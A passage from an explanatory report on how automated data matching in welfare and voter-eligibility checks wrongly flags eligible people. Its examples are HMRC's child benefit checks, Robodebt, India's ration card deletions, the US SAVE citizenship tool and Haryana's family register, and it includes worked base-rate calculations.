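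Payroll records can clear only people with an employer, who accounted for 38% of the eligible families in the first rollout. The others, such as self-employed parents and those caring for children full-time, still have to answer the letter. The month's notice matters most to them, since HMRC's payroll records cannot confirm that they live in Britain.

### Savings and the case for continuing

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or roughly £6,300 for each of about 9,500 ineligible claims. A family with two children receives about £45 a week, so this is well over two years of payments for such a family. The estimate must therefore include money that HMRC expects it would have gone on paying, as well as payments it has already stopped. HMRC has to judge how long each family would have kept claiming, and any eligible person who lost the benefit by failing to reply would wrongly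 count as a saving.

The savings were less than half of the £128 million HMRC had expected in the first year, largely because it found fewer than the 20,475 ineligible claims it had planned to find. Its five-year forecast of £366 million assumed about 75,000 ineligible claims, close to the 77,000 one gets by applying the pilot's results to all 6.9 million families. HMRC told the Treasury Committee in September 2026 that it expected to save less than the £350 million published in the 2024 budget.

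The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying such methods despite this experience. The Treasury Committee was harsher and called HMRC's approach cavalier. The two positions are compatible, since the auditors also found that HMRC had suspended more eligible families than it needed to. HMRC defends the data on the grounds that it can contact fewer than 2% of claimants instead of regularly asking everybody to reconfirm their eligibility. This is a good argument for using travel records to decide whom to write to, but it does not justify stopping payments before anybody replies.

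Waiting would have cost little. If each of the 9,300 ineligible families had two children and received the benefit for another month, HMRC would have paid out about £1.8 million more, or 3% of the estimated savings. It could also have tried to recover that money. Meanwhile, 14,400 eligible families would have kept their income during the enquiry, provided they replied in time.

Since the audit, HMRC has moved the second rollout from trial to normal operation. To make up some of the lost savings, it is working with the Home Office to extend the period in which it looks for absences. It promises to exclude absences from before the child benefit award and to avoid investigating people again for the same reason. Neither safeguard would exclude an old holiday like Pilbrow's, although the payroll check would probably clear him now.

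The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) reports that HMRC's estimate of child benefit fraud and error was still £270 million in 2025–26, and that the Comptroller and Auditor General again qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts. HMRC does not expect its work on residency to reduce the estimate until the 2027–28 accounts. The DWP is considering using the same travel data for its own, much larger benefits.

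### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt, a government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid benefits, produced false debts from tax records that were often accurate. Centrelink, the welfare agency, calculates unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and claimants report their earnings for each one. The tax office's records showed how much an employer had paid someone over a year or another period of employment, which was enough for income tax because that depends on the annual total.

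Robodebt's software spread this total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the claimant's reports. If the average was higher, Centrelink asked the claimant to explain the difference. People who could not produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, could receive a debt calculated from the average.

Suppose a casual warehouse worker called Ruth earns $1,500 in each of 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and claims nothing for them. In the other 13 she earns nothing and receives the full benefit of $550. Under this example's simplified rules, a claimant can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. Ruth has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

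Her employer keeps her on its books all year and reports total pay of $19,500, which is also correct. Divided by 26, it comes to $750 a fortnight:

benefit due on averaged income = $550 − 0.5 × ($750 − $150) = $250

Centrelink paid her $550 in each fortnight without work, so the software calculates an overpayment of $300 for each one. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of $3,900. Averaging moved $9,750 of her earnings from fortnights when she claimed nothing to fortnights when she had no work. The average would have been accurate if she had earned $750 every fortnight. The method therefore worked for people with steady wages but failed for casual workers, who are especially likely to need benefits between jobs.

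In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student, that a debt calculated this way was not valid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

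## Why small error rates exclude many eligible people

HMRC's travel check failed largely because the records could not prove where a family lived. Better evidence would have helped, but even a check that correctly clears 99% of eligible people can be wrong about most of the people it flags. This happens when nearly everyone checked is eligible, because the 1% of eligible people wrongly flagged can outnumber all the ineligible people.

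### How to work out the share of wrong flags

The base rate, *p*, is the share of the people checked who really are ineligible. Let *f* be the chance that the check flags an eligible person and *d* the chance that it flags an ineligible one. Among *N* people, *Np* are ineligible, and the check flags *Npd* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are eligible, and it flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. Dividing the wrong flags by all the flags cancels *N*:

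share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*]

If officials investigate every flag and judge each case correctly, the confirmed rate is one minus this share.

Suppose a food programme has a million recipients, and its check flags 1% of eligible people and 90% of ineligible ones. The 1% is realistic, since HMRC's pilot produced travel matches for about 1% of the eligible families in its random sample.

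| Base rate | Ineligible people | Correctly flagged | Eligible people flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 160,000 | 144,000 | 8,400 | 6% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows. A company selling it could truthfully advertise that it clears 99% of eligible people, but a buyer still wouldn't know whether 6% or 92% of its flags would be wrong.

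When few people are ineligible, catching more of them barely reduces the share of flags that are wrong. If the check in the last row caught every ineligible person, 91% of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% instead would reduce that share to 53%. As a rough rule, most flags are right only if the chance of wrongly flagging an eligible person is smaller than the base rate.

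Each additional register used in an eligibility check increases the share of eligible people who are wrongly flagged. Suppose an agency uses five registers, each of which wrongly flags 1% of eligible people, and the errors are independent. An eligible person passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so 4.9% of eligible people are flagged. If 2% of one million recipients are ineligible, the registers wrongly flag about 48,000 of the 980,000 eligible recipients. Even if they also flagged all 20,000 ineligible recipients, 71% of the people flagged would be eligible.

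In practice, errors in different registers overlap to some extent. If a program confuses Selvam with a richer man, it may record him as owning that man's van, house and company, but he is only one wrongly flagged person. If every register were wrong about the same people, the total share wrongly flagged would stay at 1%.

Household rules have the opposite effect, because a flag on one member can cancel the card for the whole household. A family of five checked against five registers has 25 chances of an error. Under the same assumptions, 22% of eligible families of that size would receive at least one wrong flag.

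### India's food programme

India's Rightful Targeting exercise shows how hard it is in practice to find what share of flags are wrong. In 2024–25 the central food department searched its own database for suspicious cards, such as duplicates, unused ("silent") cards, cards for people over 100 and single-member cards held by children. It also checked cardholders against the national identity database and the records of the income-tax, customs, road transport and company authorities. The exercise flagged about 85.1 million people, according to Deccan Herald, or roughly one in ten of those the programme covers.

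The department sent the list to the states for field verification, which means checking records through visits, measurements or interviews. A minister later told parliament that the states had deleted 21.2 million people, or 25% of those flagged. The share of checked flags that were correct can't be calculated from this, because the minister's answer did not include the number of people the states had checked. If they checked everyone flagged and deleted only ineligible people, 75% of the flags were wrong. If they checked only the 21.2 million they deleted, the eligibility of the other 64 million is unknown.

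Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, has released results from checks on one type of flag. The tax authority had identified 1.692 million cardholders whose incomes appeared to exceed the limit of 200,000 rupees a year in rural areas and 300,000 in towns. Supply inspectors had finished checking 910,378 of them and confirmed 503,088 as ineligible, according to Millennium Post's *UP*.

| | India, all flags | Uttar Pradesh, tax flags |
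|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85.1 million people | 1,692,374 cardholders |
| Checked | No figure | 910,378 |
| Confirmed ineligible | No figure | 503,088 |
| Deleted | 21.2 million people | No figure |

Inspectors in Uttar Pradesh confirmed 55% of the flagged cases they checked. Dividing the confirmed cases by all flagged cases gives 30%, which is too low because it counts every unchecked case as a wrong flag. Possible reasons why inspectors did not confirm the other 407,290 cases they checked include old income figures, linkage errors and families whose income had since fallen.

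Uttar Pradesh has roughly 36 million ration cards. If the unchecked flags are wrong as often as the checked ones, the tax data wrongly flagged about 757,000 cards, which is 2% of all cards but 45% of those flagged.

The 55% should not be applied to all of India's 85.1 million flags, because a tax record and an unused card are very different evidence. Someone who has not collected grain for six months may have died, become better off or gone to another state for work. In Jharkhand, where the list included such people, officials were removing 26% of those the central government had identified, about 163,000 people, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026).

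Not all the deleted people were impostors, although Deccan Herald calls them "fake". The total of 21.2 million includes duplicate entries and dead people's names, which can be removed without anybody losing food. It also includes real people who no longer qualify, such as a shopkeeper who now earns too much, and people wrongly excluded, such as a labourer with somebody else's income on his record.

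An agency can reduce wrong flags by acting only on data well beyond the legal limit. Delhi's income-based cancellations applied to households earning above 600,000 rupees a year, when the limit was 120,000. A tax record would have to overstate an eligible family's income more than fivefold to exclude it. The Pioneer reports that Delhi raised the limit to 250,000 rupees in the month it announced the cancellations, but the change did not undermine those decisions because 600,000 is also above the new limit.

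This approach lets households between the two figures keep cards they do not qualify for. It also doesn't protect families from linkage errors, because a false link can attach a very large income to a poor family. Each such mistake affects several people, since the cards Delhi cancelled for income covered about 647,000 people, more than four per card.

Minor discrepancies are a weak basis for flagging a ration card. The Hindi-language newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee found discrepancies in 29.1 million Indian ration cards, although states had digitised 99.8% of cards and linked 99.3% of beneficiaries to an identity number. Treating every discrepancy as a sign of ineligibility would flag around one card in seven.

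### Citizenship checks on American voters

Ineligible people are far rarer on voter lists than in food aid. Only citizens may vote in American federal elections, and few noncitizens register. According to Friedman and Orey (2026), *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, Utah reported in May 2026 that it had found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens among more than 2 million voter records, or about one in 38,000. A check that wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the citizens on Utah's list would have flagged about 2,000 of them to find those 52 people.

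Utah used the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system. The federal government created it in 1987 so that benefit agencies could check immigrants' status. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), now runs it. Before 2025 it was of little use for voter lists because election offices had to pay for each search, look up one person at a time and supply an immigration number that voters do not give when they register.

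In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. USCIS removed the fee, allowed bulk searches by Social Security number and added records from the Social Security Administration. A USCIS official said on a video call that the agency had tested and released the new version within two weeks, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported in February 2026.

SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in SSA's data. If those data do not show that the voter is a citizen, SAVE searches DHS's own databases, which are more accurate for people who have become citizens. But finding someone there often requires their immigration number, which the software cannot always locate. When the DHS search fails, the outcome depends on an SSA entry that may be decades old.

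Many immigrants get a Social Security number soon after arrival and become citizens years later. The Social Security Administration began recording citizenship only about 40 years ago, and it has relied on immigrants to report in person when they become citizens (Putterman, 2026, *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?*). If they don't, a record that was correct when it was made becomes wrong.

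Some people become citizens without applying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a 29-year-old college administrator named Nel, who came from South Africa at eight and became a citizen at 16 when his parents did. He had voted regularly since he was 18, but officials told him that his name had come up in a citizenship check.

The errors therefore fall mainly on voters born abroad. Texas has since found that SAVE wrongly flagged at least 578 citizens among the 18 million people checked, or about one in 31,000. If a tenth of the voters were born abroad and all the errors concerned them, their risk would be about one in 3,100.

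SAVE also returns many inconclusive results. By late August 2025 it had identified 96.3% of the voters checked as citizens, 0.5% as dead and 0.04% as noncitizens, according to a document described by ProPublica. For the other 3.1%, it could not find the person or needed more information. If a state treated these voters as noncitizens, it would flag roughly 70 to 90 more people for each apparent noncitizen, and nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

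### Results from Texas and Missouri

In October 2025 Texas announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens, and the state sent their names to county officials to investigate. In Missouri, SAVE flagged more than 1,200 people in seven large counties. The figures in the last column of the table are minimums, because some of the remaining people may also be citizens.

| Place | Flagged | Found to be citizens | Share of flags known to be wrong |
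|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, whole state | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11, later 65 | 11%, later 67% |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

The Missouri figures are the numbers of people who disappeared from the state's lists after a second search in which SAVE had more data. The county figures come from the investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, except for the later Travis County figure of 65 voters whose citizenship the Texas Department of Public Safety had already verified. That figure comes from a county filing reported by The Washington Times (2026). The lower Travis County figure dates from December 2025. The county may have identified more such voters by the time of its filing, but neither article explains the difference.

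Denton County officials established the status of only 26 of the 84 flagged voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens, and the other 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not, but staff had registered them by mistake. The remaining 58 cases were unresolved, so the share of wrong flags could be anywhere from 14%, if all 58 were noncitizens, to 83%, if all were citizens.

Texas's known error rate rose as officials checked more cases. When reporters collected results from 97 counties for the February article, just over 5% of the flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. By September 2026 the state's figure had reached 21%, according to an official statement quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). Passport records that DHS added to SAVE after the first search provided the proof for 506 of the 578 citizens.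 Like SSA's count of false deaths, the 5% figure included only the errors found by then.

Some citizens lost their registration in the meantime. In July the state told counties to immediately reinstate anyone they had removed who had already shown the Department of Public Safety proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). The department checks citizenship when people register to vote while getting a driving licence, so the state already had this evidence when it sent out the lists. The state's election chief, Jane Nelson, had written to federal officials about the errors in April (Contreras, 2026, *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool*).

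Missouri searched for about 6,000 people it already had reason to think might not be citizens, rather than its whole voter list. By itself, this should have raised the base rate and made the flags more reliable. But the information that makes a voter look like a noncitizen, such as an old immigration record, is also common among naturalised citizens. The preselection would then raise *f* along with *p*, which may be why so many of Missouri's flags were wrong.

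State officials in Missouri nevertheless told counties to block the flagged voters from voting while they reviewed the results. In Boone County, the second name on the list was a man whom one of the clerk's own staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony. In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters who were no longer flagged.

### What "98% accurate" measures

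USCIS told Congress that SAVE was 98% accurate in 2025, down from 99% in 2024, and lowered its target from 99% to 97%. According to the Washington Times, these figures measure how often staff correctly verified a record in a manual check, which takes place after SAVE fails to confirm someone's claim to be a citizen. They do not measure the share of voters SAVE gets right or the share of its flags that are correct.

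If the 98% figure means that SAVE clears 98% of citizens, it would flag the other 2%, or some 360,000 people in Texas, over 100 times the number it actually flagged. If it means that 98% of flags are right, only about 54 of the 2,724 would have been wrong, but the state found more than ten times as many wrong flags. The newspaper concludes that the one-point fall means thousands more citizens were wrongly flagged, but that depends on how many manual checks the staff carried out, which it does not report.

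USCIS told Putterman that its staff check flagged people who say they are citizens before sending results to the state. This is hard to reconcile with the Texas results if 98% of the checks were right. One possible explanation is that staff marked a check as correct when it matched the records they could see, even if those records lacked a passport or a parent's naturalisation. Another is that most of the checks behind the 98% figure concerned benefit claims, not voters.

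Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which supports the checks, told The Washington Times that 98% was good for a government program. She also praised E-Verify, a related system for checking new employees, which wrongly flags fewer than two in 1,000. That error rate may be tolerable for employment checks, but at the same rate Utah's search would have flagged up to 4,000 citizens along with its 52 confirmed or likely noncitizens.

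The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, has since measured the share of wrong flags directly. In four jurisdictions with detailed data, 22% of the people SAVE flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). That share applies only to flagged voters, and SAVE had flagged about 25,000 out of some 60 million searches by the spring of 2026. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, mistakenly describes the result as SAVE misidentifying at least one in five American voters.

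The centre concluded that SAVE performs poorly when used alone to decide who is a citizen but is valuable as an initial screen. Both conclusions fit the Texas figures. SAVE reduced 18 million voters to 2,724 cases, few enough to investigate by hand, but at least a fifth of those cases were wrong.

### Disputed counts and court rulings in 2026

In June 2026 a federal court blocked the expanded version of SAVE, but the Supreme Court allowed it to resume on 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections. Tennessee soon announced that it would use SAVE again (Kraus, 2026, *Tennessee to resume using SAVE, a controversial voter identification tool*). In October North Carolina began writing to more than 1,000 flagged voters, who could ask to leave the list or send proof of citizenship. The state's election board described replying as voluntary (Knutson and Rice, 2026, *North Carolina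 sends vague letter to voters flagged by citizenship database*).

The ruling had little immediate effect. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found that the search for noncitizens had produced too few removals to affect the elections. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, argues that SAVE will not change election administration much and could slightly improve the voter lists. The small number of noncitizens on the lists supports the first claim. Whether the lists improve depends on how many citizens the states remove by mistake.

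DHS has also published larger counts that are harder to assess. Its report on Georgia listed 2,549 noncitizens as of 22 June 2026, according to the Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report*. Groves (2026) found in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the voter list. The DHS report therefore counted many people as registered voters even though Georgia had not accepted their applications.

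In July DHS announced that it had found 250,000 noncitizens on the voter lists of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) reports that DHS did not disclose its method and that officials in those states doubted the result. The four states have around 40 million registered voters, so 250,000 is about 0.6% of them. Seven states that had published SAVE results by February found a rate of about 0.01%, even including people flagged in error. A method that wrongly flagged 0.6% of citizens would have produced all 250,000 matches even if the lists contained no noncitizens.

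### What it costs to miss ineligible people

Wrongful inclusion is much more common in some programmes than noncitizen registration is in American elections. India's state auditor found that 16% of the pension households in Telangana that it could compare with survey data appeared ineligible. Even if a third of those findings came from survey errors, more than 10% of the households compared would be ineligible, and more than nine in ten flags from a check as accurate as the one in the first table would be correct. Not using such a check would leave hundreds of thousands of doubtful pensions unexamined.

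In India's food programme, each person on an ordinary priority card receives 5 kg of grain a month. If all 21.2 million deletions were correct and everyone removed had been collecting their share, the government would save about 1.3 million tonnes a year. The true saving is smaller, because nobody was drawing grain on the silent cards. An ineligible family can also take a place that an eligible one needs, because Indian law limits how many people each state may cover. Delhi had more than 300,000 long-pending applications when it cancelled 179,825 cards, and it planned to issue around 200,000 new ones.

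In November 2026 the Indian government was preparing another nationwide removal drive after its food department found people with cars, air conditioners and government jobs receiving free grain, according to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026).

Noncitizens do sometimes vote. In Florida, Alachua County removed nine people from a list of about 162,600 after checks that used SAVE, and three of the nine had voted in the previous four years. Texas referred 117 people for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*). Seven people face charges of voting illegally or falsely claiming citizenship (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal charges announced in Texas are part of broader Trump focus*). A noncitizen who votes risks prison and deportation, so people like the 14 whom Denton County registered by mistake also benefit if officials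 find the error before an election.

How cautious a check should be depends on the share of recipients who are ineligible. Suppose the food programme with a million recipients makes its rule for flagging people stricter, so that wrongful flags fall from 1% to 0.5% of eligible people, but the share of ineligible people it catches also falls from 90% to 80%.

| Base rate | Eligible people no longer flagged | Additional ineligible people missed |
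|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4,200 | 16,000 |
| 2% | 4,900 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,995 | 100 |

When 0.1% of the people checked are ineligible, the stricter rule avoids flagging 50 eligible people for each additional ineligible person it misses. When 16% are ineligible, it misses almost four additional ineligible people for each eligible person it avoids flagging. If the agency stops benefits based on the flag alone, it also has to decide how much worse it is to deprive a hungry family of 25 kg of grain a month than to give the same grain to a family that can afford to buy it.

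Investigating before acting makes this choice much easier, because a wrong flag then leads to a visit or a letter instead of the loss of a family's food. With the original check, officials would investigate about 1.5 flags for each ineligible person found at a base rate of 2%, and about 12 at 0.1%. If they chose people at random, they would have to investigate 50 people at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower. So even at 0.1%, where 92% of flags are wrong, the check cuts the number of investigations needed by a factor of about 80. At that rate, the investigations pay for themselves if each one costs less than a twelfth of what the agency saves by ending a wrongful payment.

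## How a wrong record spreads and persists

Investigating a flag protects a family from one wrong decision, but may leave the wrong entry in place. If an officer visits Kamala, sees no van and clears her card, the vehicle register still lists a van under Selvam's name. The next agency to check the register will flag the family again, perhaps over a pension or a school grant.

In one extreme case, a Dutch man named Steven Romet had his driving licence stolen in September 1995, and by March 1997 the authorities had registered 1,737 vehicles in his name, according to NJCM's *European Court*, a summary by a Dutch human rights organisation. The text of the judgment on lagen.nu indicates that people registered them by showing the stolen licence. The tax office billed Romet for the vehicles, and prosecutors pursued him over missing insurance and traffic offences. The police detained him, and he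 lost his welfare benefits because the registrations made him appear to have ample means.

Correcting an entry does not automatically repair the damage. An agency may still hold an outdated copy, and it may have used the entry to calculate something else, such as a household's income. Past decisions also stand until somebody reopens them. Suppose eight agencies have used the entry about Selvam's van, and each has a 90% chance of putting things right within a year of the correction. If the chances are independent, the probability that all eight do so is 0.9⁸, or 43%, which leaves a 57% chance that the family still has a problem with at least one agency after a year.

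### The Dutch civil registry

In *The digital cage*, Peeters and Widlak (2018) studied how wrong records spread and persist in the Dutch civil registry, the population register whose addresses CBS checks by home visits. A master data management system distributes the registry's entries to other public bodies, so every agency receives the same authoritative version of each fact.

In *The Digital Cage*, a talk about the book he wrote with Peeters, Widlak describes Esther, a model citizen who travels abroad so often for work that she loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her voting rights. Dutch law requires residents to deregister if they will spend more than eight months of a year abroad. A person's registry entry determines where they officially live, but other bodies also use it to decide whether they may park outside their house or receive a voting pass.

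Widlak blames the design of the system. The government does not know who uses the data or how an error will affect the person concerned, so it cannot see or correct the problems it causes. Nouws et al. (2022) use the term "digital cage" for systems so rigid that automation creates its own reality. An official may believe the person and still be unable to act against the record.

Çapkurt, an administrative law scholar at Leiden University, argues that the government can see more and more about citizens, but they cannot check how it handles their data (quoted in Leiden University, 2024).

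Widlak and Peeters (2020), in *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, divide the harm from an administrative error into two parts. The burden of correction is the effort of getting the error fixed, such as letters, trips and days off work. The burden of consequence is the harm the error itself does, including lost benefits and distress. Their example is a Dutch woman who had years of trouble after her car was stolen because the police made a registration error. Sharing data can increase both burdens, because the error reaches more agencies and the person may have to get it corrected at each one.

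This research shows how such a chain of events can happen, but not how often it does. The 2020 article relies on one woman's case, which the researchers chose because it was exemplary. People with severe problems are also more likely to come to a researcher's attention. CBS estimated that the register was wrong about some 465,000 people, most of whom have presumably not had troubles like Esther's.

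The claim that information technology makes errors worse is harder to support, because it requires a comparison. Romet's troubles began in the 1990s, before the Netherlands built its present system of linked base registers. In Uttar Pradesh, a 70-year-old widow named Bhagwani Devi lost her house and land after her brother-in-law got officials to declare her dead. This did not require automated matching; her family suspects a bribe, according to DW. Comparing similar errors before and after agencies began to share a register would provide better evidence.

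Young, Compton and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, expected automation to improve accuracy in simple programmes and worsen it in complex ones. They found that complexity seems to affect the number of errors, but left open whether technology can reduce the effect.

### Haryana's family register

The Indian state of Haryana has gone further than most in making several benefits depend on one register, the Parivar Pehchan Patra (family identity register), which covers about 28 million people. An adult in each family declares its members, income and other details, and the state verifies each entry. According to Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23* (2023), a government reply to the state assembly, the register's main purpose is to provide benefits without making people submit documents or visit offices.

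The state also expected the register to correct old errors. When Navin Kumar registered, he found he was listed as dead because the death certificate for his father, who died in 2018, had been issued in Kumar's name. Magzter's *One ID Many Benefits* reported that the chief minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, was confident the register would be a "game changer" for such problems.

The register's income figure affects both food cards and pensions. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023) lists the ways the state verifies it. Officials compare the declared income with tax returns, government payrolls, factory wage records and payments to farmers for their crops. They also estimate income from the family's electricity use. If the register links a family to a neighbour's electricity account, the family can look too rich for subsidised grain. Local committees of a government employee,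 a computer operator, a volunteer, a social worker and a student also assess income, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" turns the five opinions into one figure.

### Living people listed as dead

The government's reply to the assembly explains one way the register comes to list living people as dead. Anyone who reports a death must enter the dead person's national identity number. Some people enter their own by mistake, and the family register then automatically marks them as dead. A son who reports his father's death can lose his own benefits this way. Matching on a unique number prevents confusion between people with similar names, but when someone enters the wrong person's number, it records the death against that person every time.

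The same entry also affects other members of the family. According to The Tribune, in September 2022 the register showed many pensioners as dead and many widows' husbands as alive, so the state stopped paying the pensioners and the widows. At a public hearing in Rohtak, Khattar gave 2,500 rupees to one woman whose pension had stopped and promised to restore such pensions by the following month. Also in September, Dhuli Chand, who was over 100, dressed as a bridegroom and rode in a chariot with a band to convince officials in Rohtak that he was alive. The Reporters' Collective counts him among thousands whom the register wrongly showed as dead.

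False death records are probably a small share of all death records. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Number Pension Beneficiaries* shows that the state ended 71,873 old-age pensions because of death in 2022. That is about 4% of the 1.75 million pensions it was paying that April, a plausible death rate for people of that age. Between July 2021 and August 2023, the state received 7,583 requests to mark somebody as alive and settled 7,423 of them.

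In September 2026 Punjab Kesari reported on Surjan Singh, an 80-year-old who lives at home with his wife in Faridabad. Pension records listed him as having died on 26 March 2025, and his pension had stopped.

### Other people's vehicles

In Sirsa district, the number of people with cards for families below the poverty line fell from 292,000 to 258,000 in the first half of 2025, according to The Tribune's *Data errors in family IDs wipe out BPL benefits for hundreds*. Many of the 34,000 may have become ineligible, but some lost their cards because the register listed other people's property as theirs. Mahaveer Prasad, a temple priest, said it listed him as owning three vehicles when he had only a bicycle. Manoj Kumar, a vegetable seller who lives in a rented house, went to collect his ration and learned that he was also recorded as owning three vehicles, according to a separate Tribune article.

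At least one of these errors was a false link, in which the register listed Mahender Kumar of Beharwala village as the owner of a car that belonged to a man of the same name in a nearby village. Virender Sehrawat, the official who made this public, acknowledged other genuine cases. He also said that some claimants were hiding vehicles by not registering them in their own names, so that they could draw benefits.

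Sirsa's food controller said his department no longer managed the cards and that the Citizen Resources Information Department, which keeps the family register, handled them entirely. Sehrawat, who represents that department in the district, said its research wing was investigating. Errors about vehicles also involve the transport office. Raghuveer Singh, whose family ID lists a plot of city land that he says he doesn't own, complained through the chief minister's office and received a call from the district administration, but the entry remained.

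Officials have a reason not to check whether the register is correct. According to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich*, some told a reporter who visited three states that they follow the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". People do hide wealth, but the same reasoning leads officials to disbelieve everyone who denies owning a car.

### What the official counts show

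In February 2023 the government told the assembly that it had withheld 104,655 pensions on the basis of the family register and restored 67,614 of them, or 65%. The figures varied widely by district and year, and Haryana Vidhan Sabha gives the breakdown in an annex.

| Pensions withheld | Number | Restored by 18 February 2023 | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, whole state | 50,864 | 31,278 | 61% |
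| 2022–23, Yamunanagar district | 35,535 | 32,741 | 92% |
| 2022–23, all other districts | 18,256 | 3,595 | 20% |

Yamunanagar accounts for about two-thirds of the pensions withheld in 2022–23. The most likely explanation is a single faulty batch of data, though the answer does not include one. Elsewhere, officials had restored far fewer of the recently withheld pensions than of the older ones. This suggests that corrections often took many months, although the reasons for stopping pensions may also have changed. Nearly 20,000 pensions withheld in 2021–22 were still unpaid more than ten months after that year ended, though some of those pensioners were dead or ineligible.

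Another answer on the same subject gave the number of pensions withheld since May 2022 as only 21,034. Leaving out Yamunanagar would explain most of the gap, since the other districts withheld 18,256 in that financial year.

By August 2023 the government reported that it had stopped 63,353 old-age pensions and restored 44,050 of them. It had confirmed that 17,661 of the remaining 19,303 pensioners were dead, about 28% of those whose pensions it had stopped. It called these deaths conclusively proven because the national death register listed them. But false deaths enter the family register from that same death register, so checking it again cannot reveal that someone typed the wrong identity number, and some of the 17,661 may be alive.

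Wrongly stopped pensions are hard to find in the state's regular statistics. The pension table for 2019 to 2023 has categories for death, remarriage, excess income and missing documents, but none for official error. It also seems to leave out pensions that officials stopped and then restored, since its total was lower in 2022 than in 2021 despite the events in Yamunanagar. Rebelo describes how journalists tried to count the errors by filing close to a hundred information requests. They received hundreds of thousands of names, too many to visit, so they looked for people who also appeared in local news or court petitions.

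The food card figures are even harder to interpret. The state cancelled the cards of 960,235 families in December 2022 and had reissued 130,068, or 14%, by February. ThePrint reported a different figure from the deputy chief minister, 841,000, but referred to it as families in one sentence and people in another. As in Telangana, the state rechecked only families who asked, and only about two months had passed, so some of the other cancellations may have been wrong.

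### The state's reply

Haryana attributes the stopped pensions to information that families supplied about themselves. Families did supply some of the entries, but the state's own account of how living people were recorded as dead involves another register and an automatic link.

Its stronger argument is that the register has helped more people than it has excluded. The number of subsidised ration cards rose from 2.7 million in January 2022 to 3.66 million in August 2023, and 103,828 people had received an old-age pension without applying. The earlier system also had serious faults. A 2010 court petition named public servants and large landowners who held cards meant for the poor, and alleged that one family had split itself on paper to get several.

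The unprompted pensions also provide a measure of the register's accuracy. Before starting a payment, officials ask whether the person agrees. By August 2023, 18,871 people had refused because the information about them was wrong, which the government described as "only 10.1%" of those the register had proposed. These errors did little harm because officials asked before they acted, whereas they stopped payments to the 63,353 existing pensioners without asking first.

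In February 2026 Khattar's successor, Nayab Singh Saini, denied that the state had cancelled pensions. He said that officials had found discrepancies in nearly 130,000 cases and were checking them while payments continued, according to Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026). He asked how the number of pensioners could have risen to over two million if the government had been cutting pensions. The total can rise despite wrongful removals if the state adds more new pensioners than it removes.

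Saini also cited an exercise from 2011, when 16 districts were paying 1,598,126 pensions but only 1,144,098 recipients opened the bank accounts the state asked for. He treated the difference, about 454,000, as a sign of fake beneficiaries. Many of these recipients probably were fake, but the figure would also include frail people who could not get to a bank.

In June 2026 the state told pensioners to verify their date of birth in the family register within 30 days or lose their pensions, Punjab Kesari reported. Two weeks later the state relaxed the rule for people who lacked the five accepted documents, according to the same newspaper. In July it announced that inspectors would visit the homes of about 400,000 families whose ration cards it had cancelled. Cancellations continued, and in September 13,265 people lost their cards, mainly because of higher recorded incomes and large electricity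 bills, according to Punjab Kesari.

### When an exclusion becomes a record

While the ration shop refuses to serve Kamala, her card shows no purchases. After a few months, a program that looks for unused cards may list hers as inactive, like the 15.8 million that the Indian government said it would disable. This second flag would have nothing to do with the van, so it would remain even if Selvam got the vehicle register corrected.

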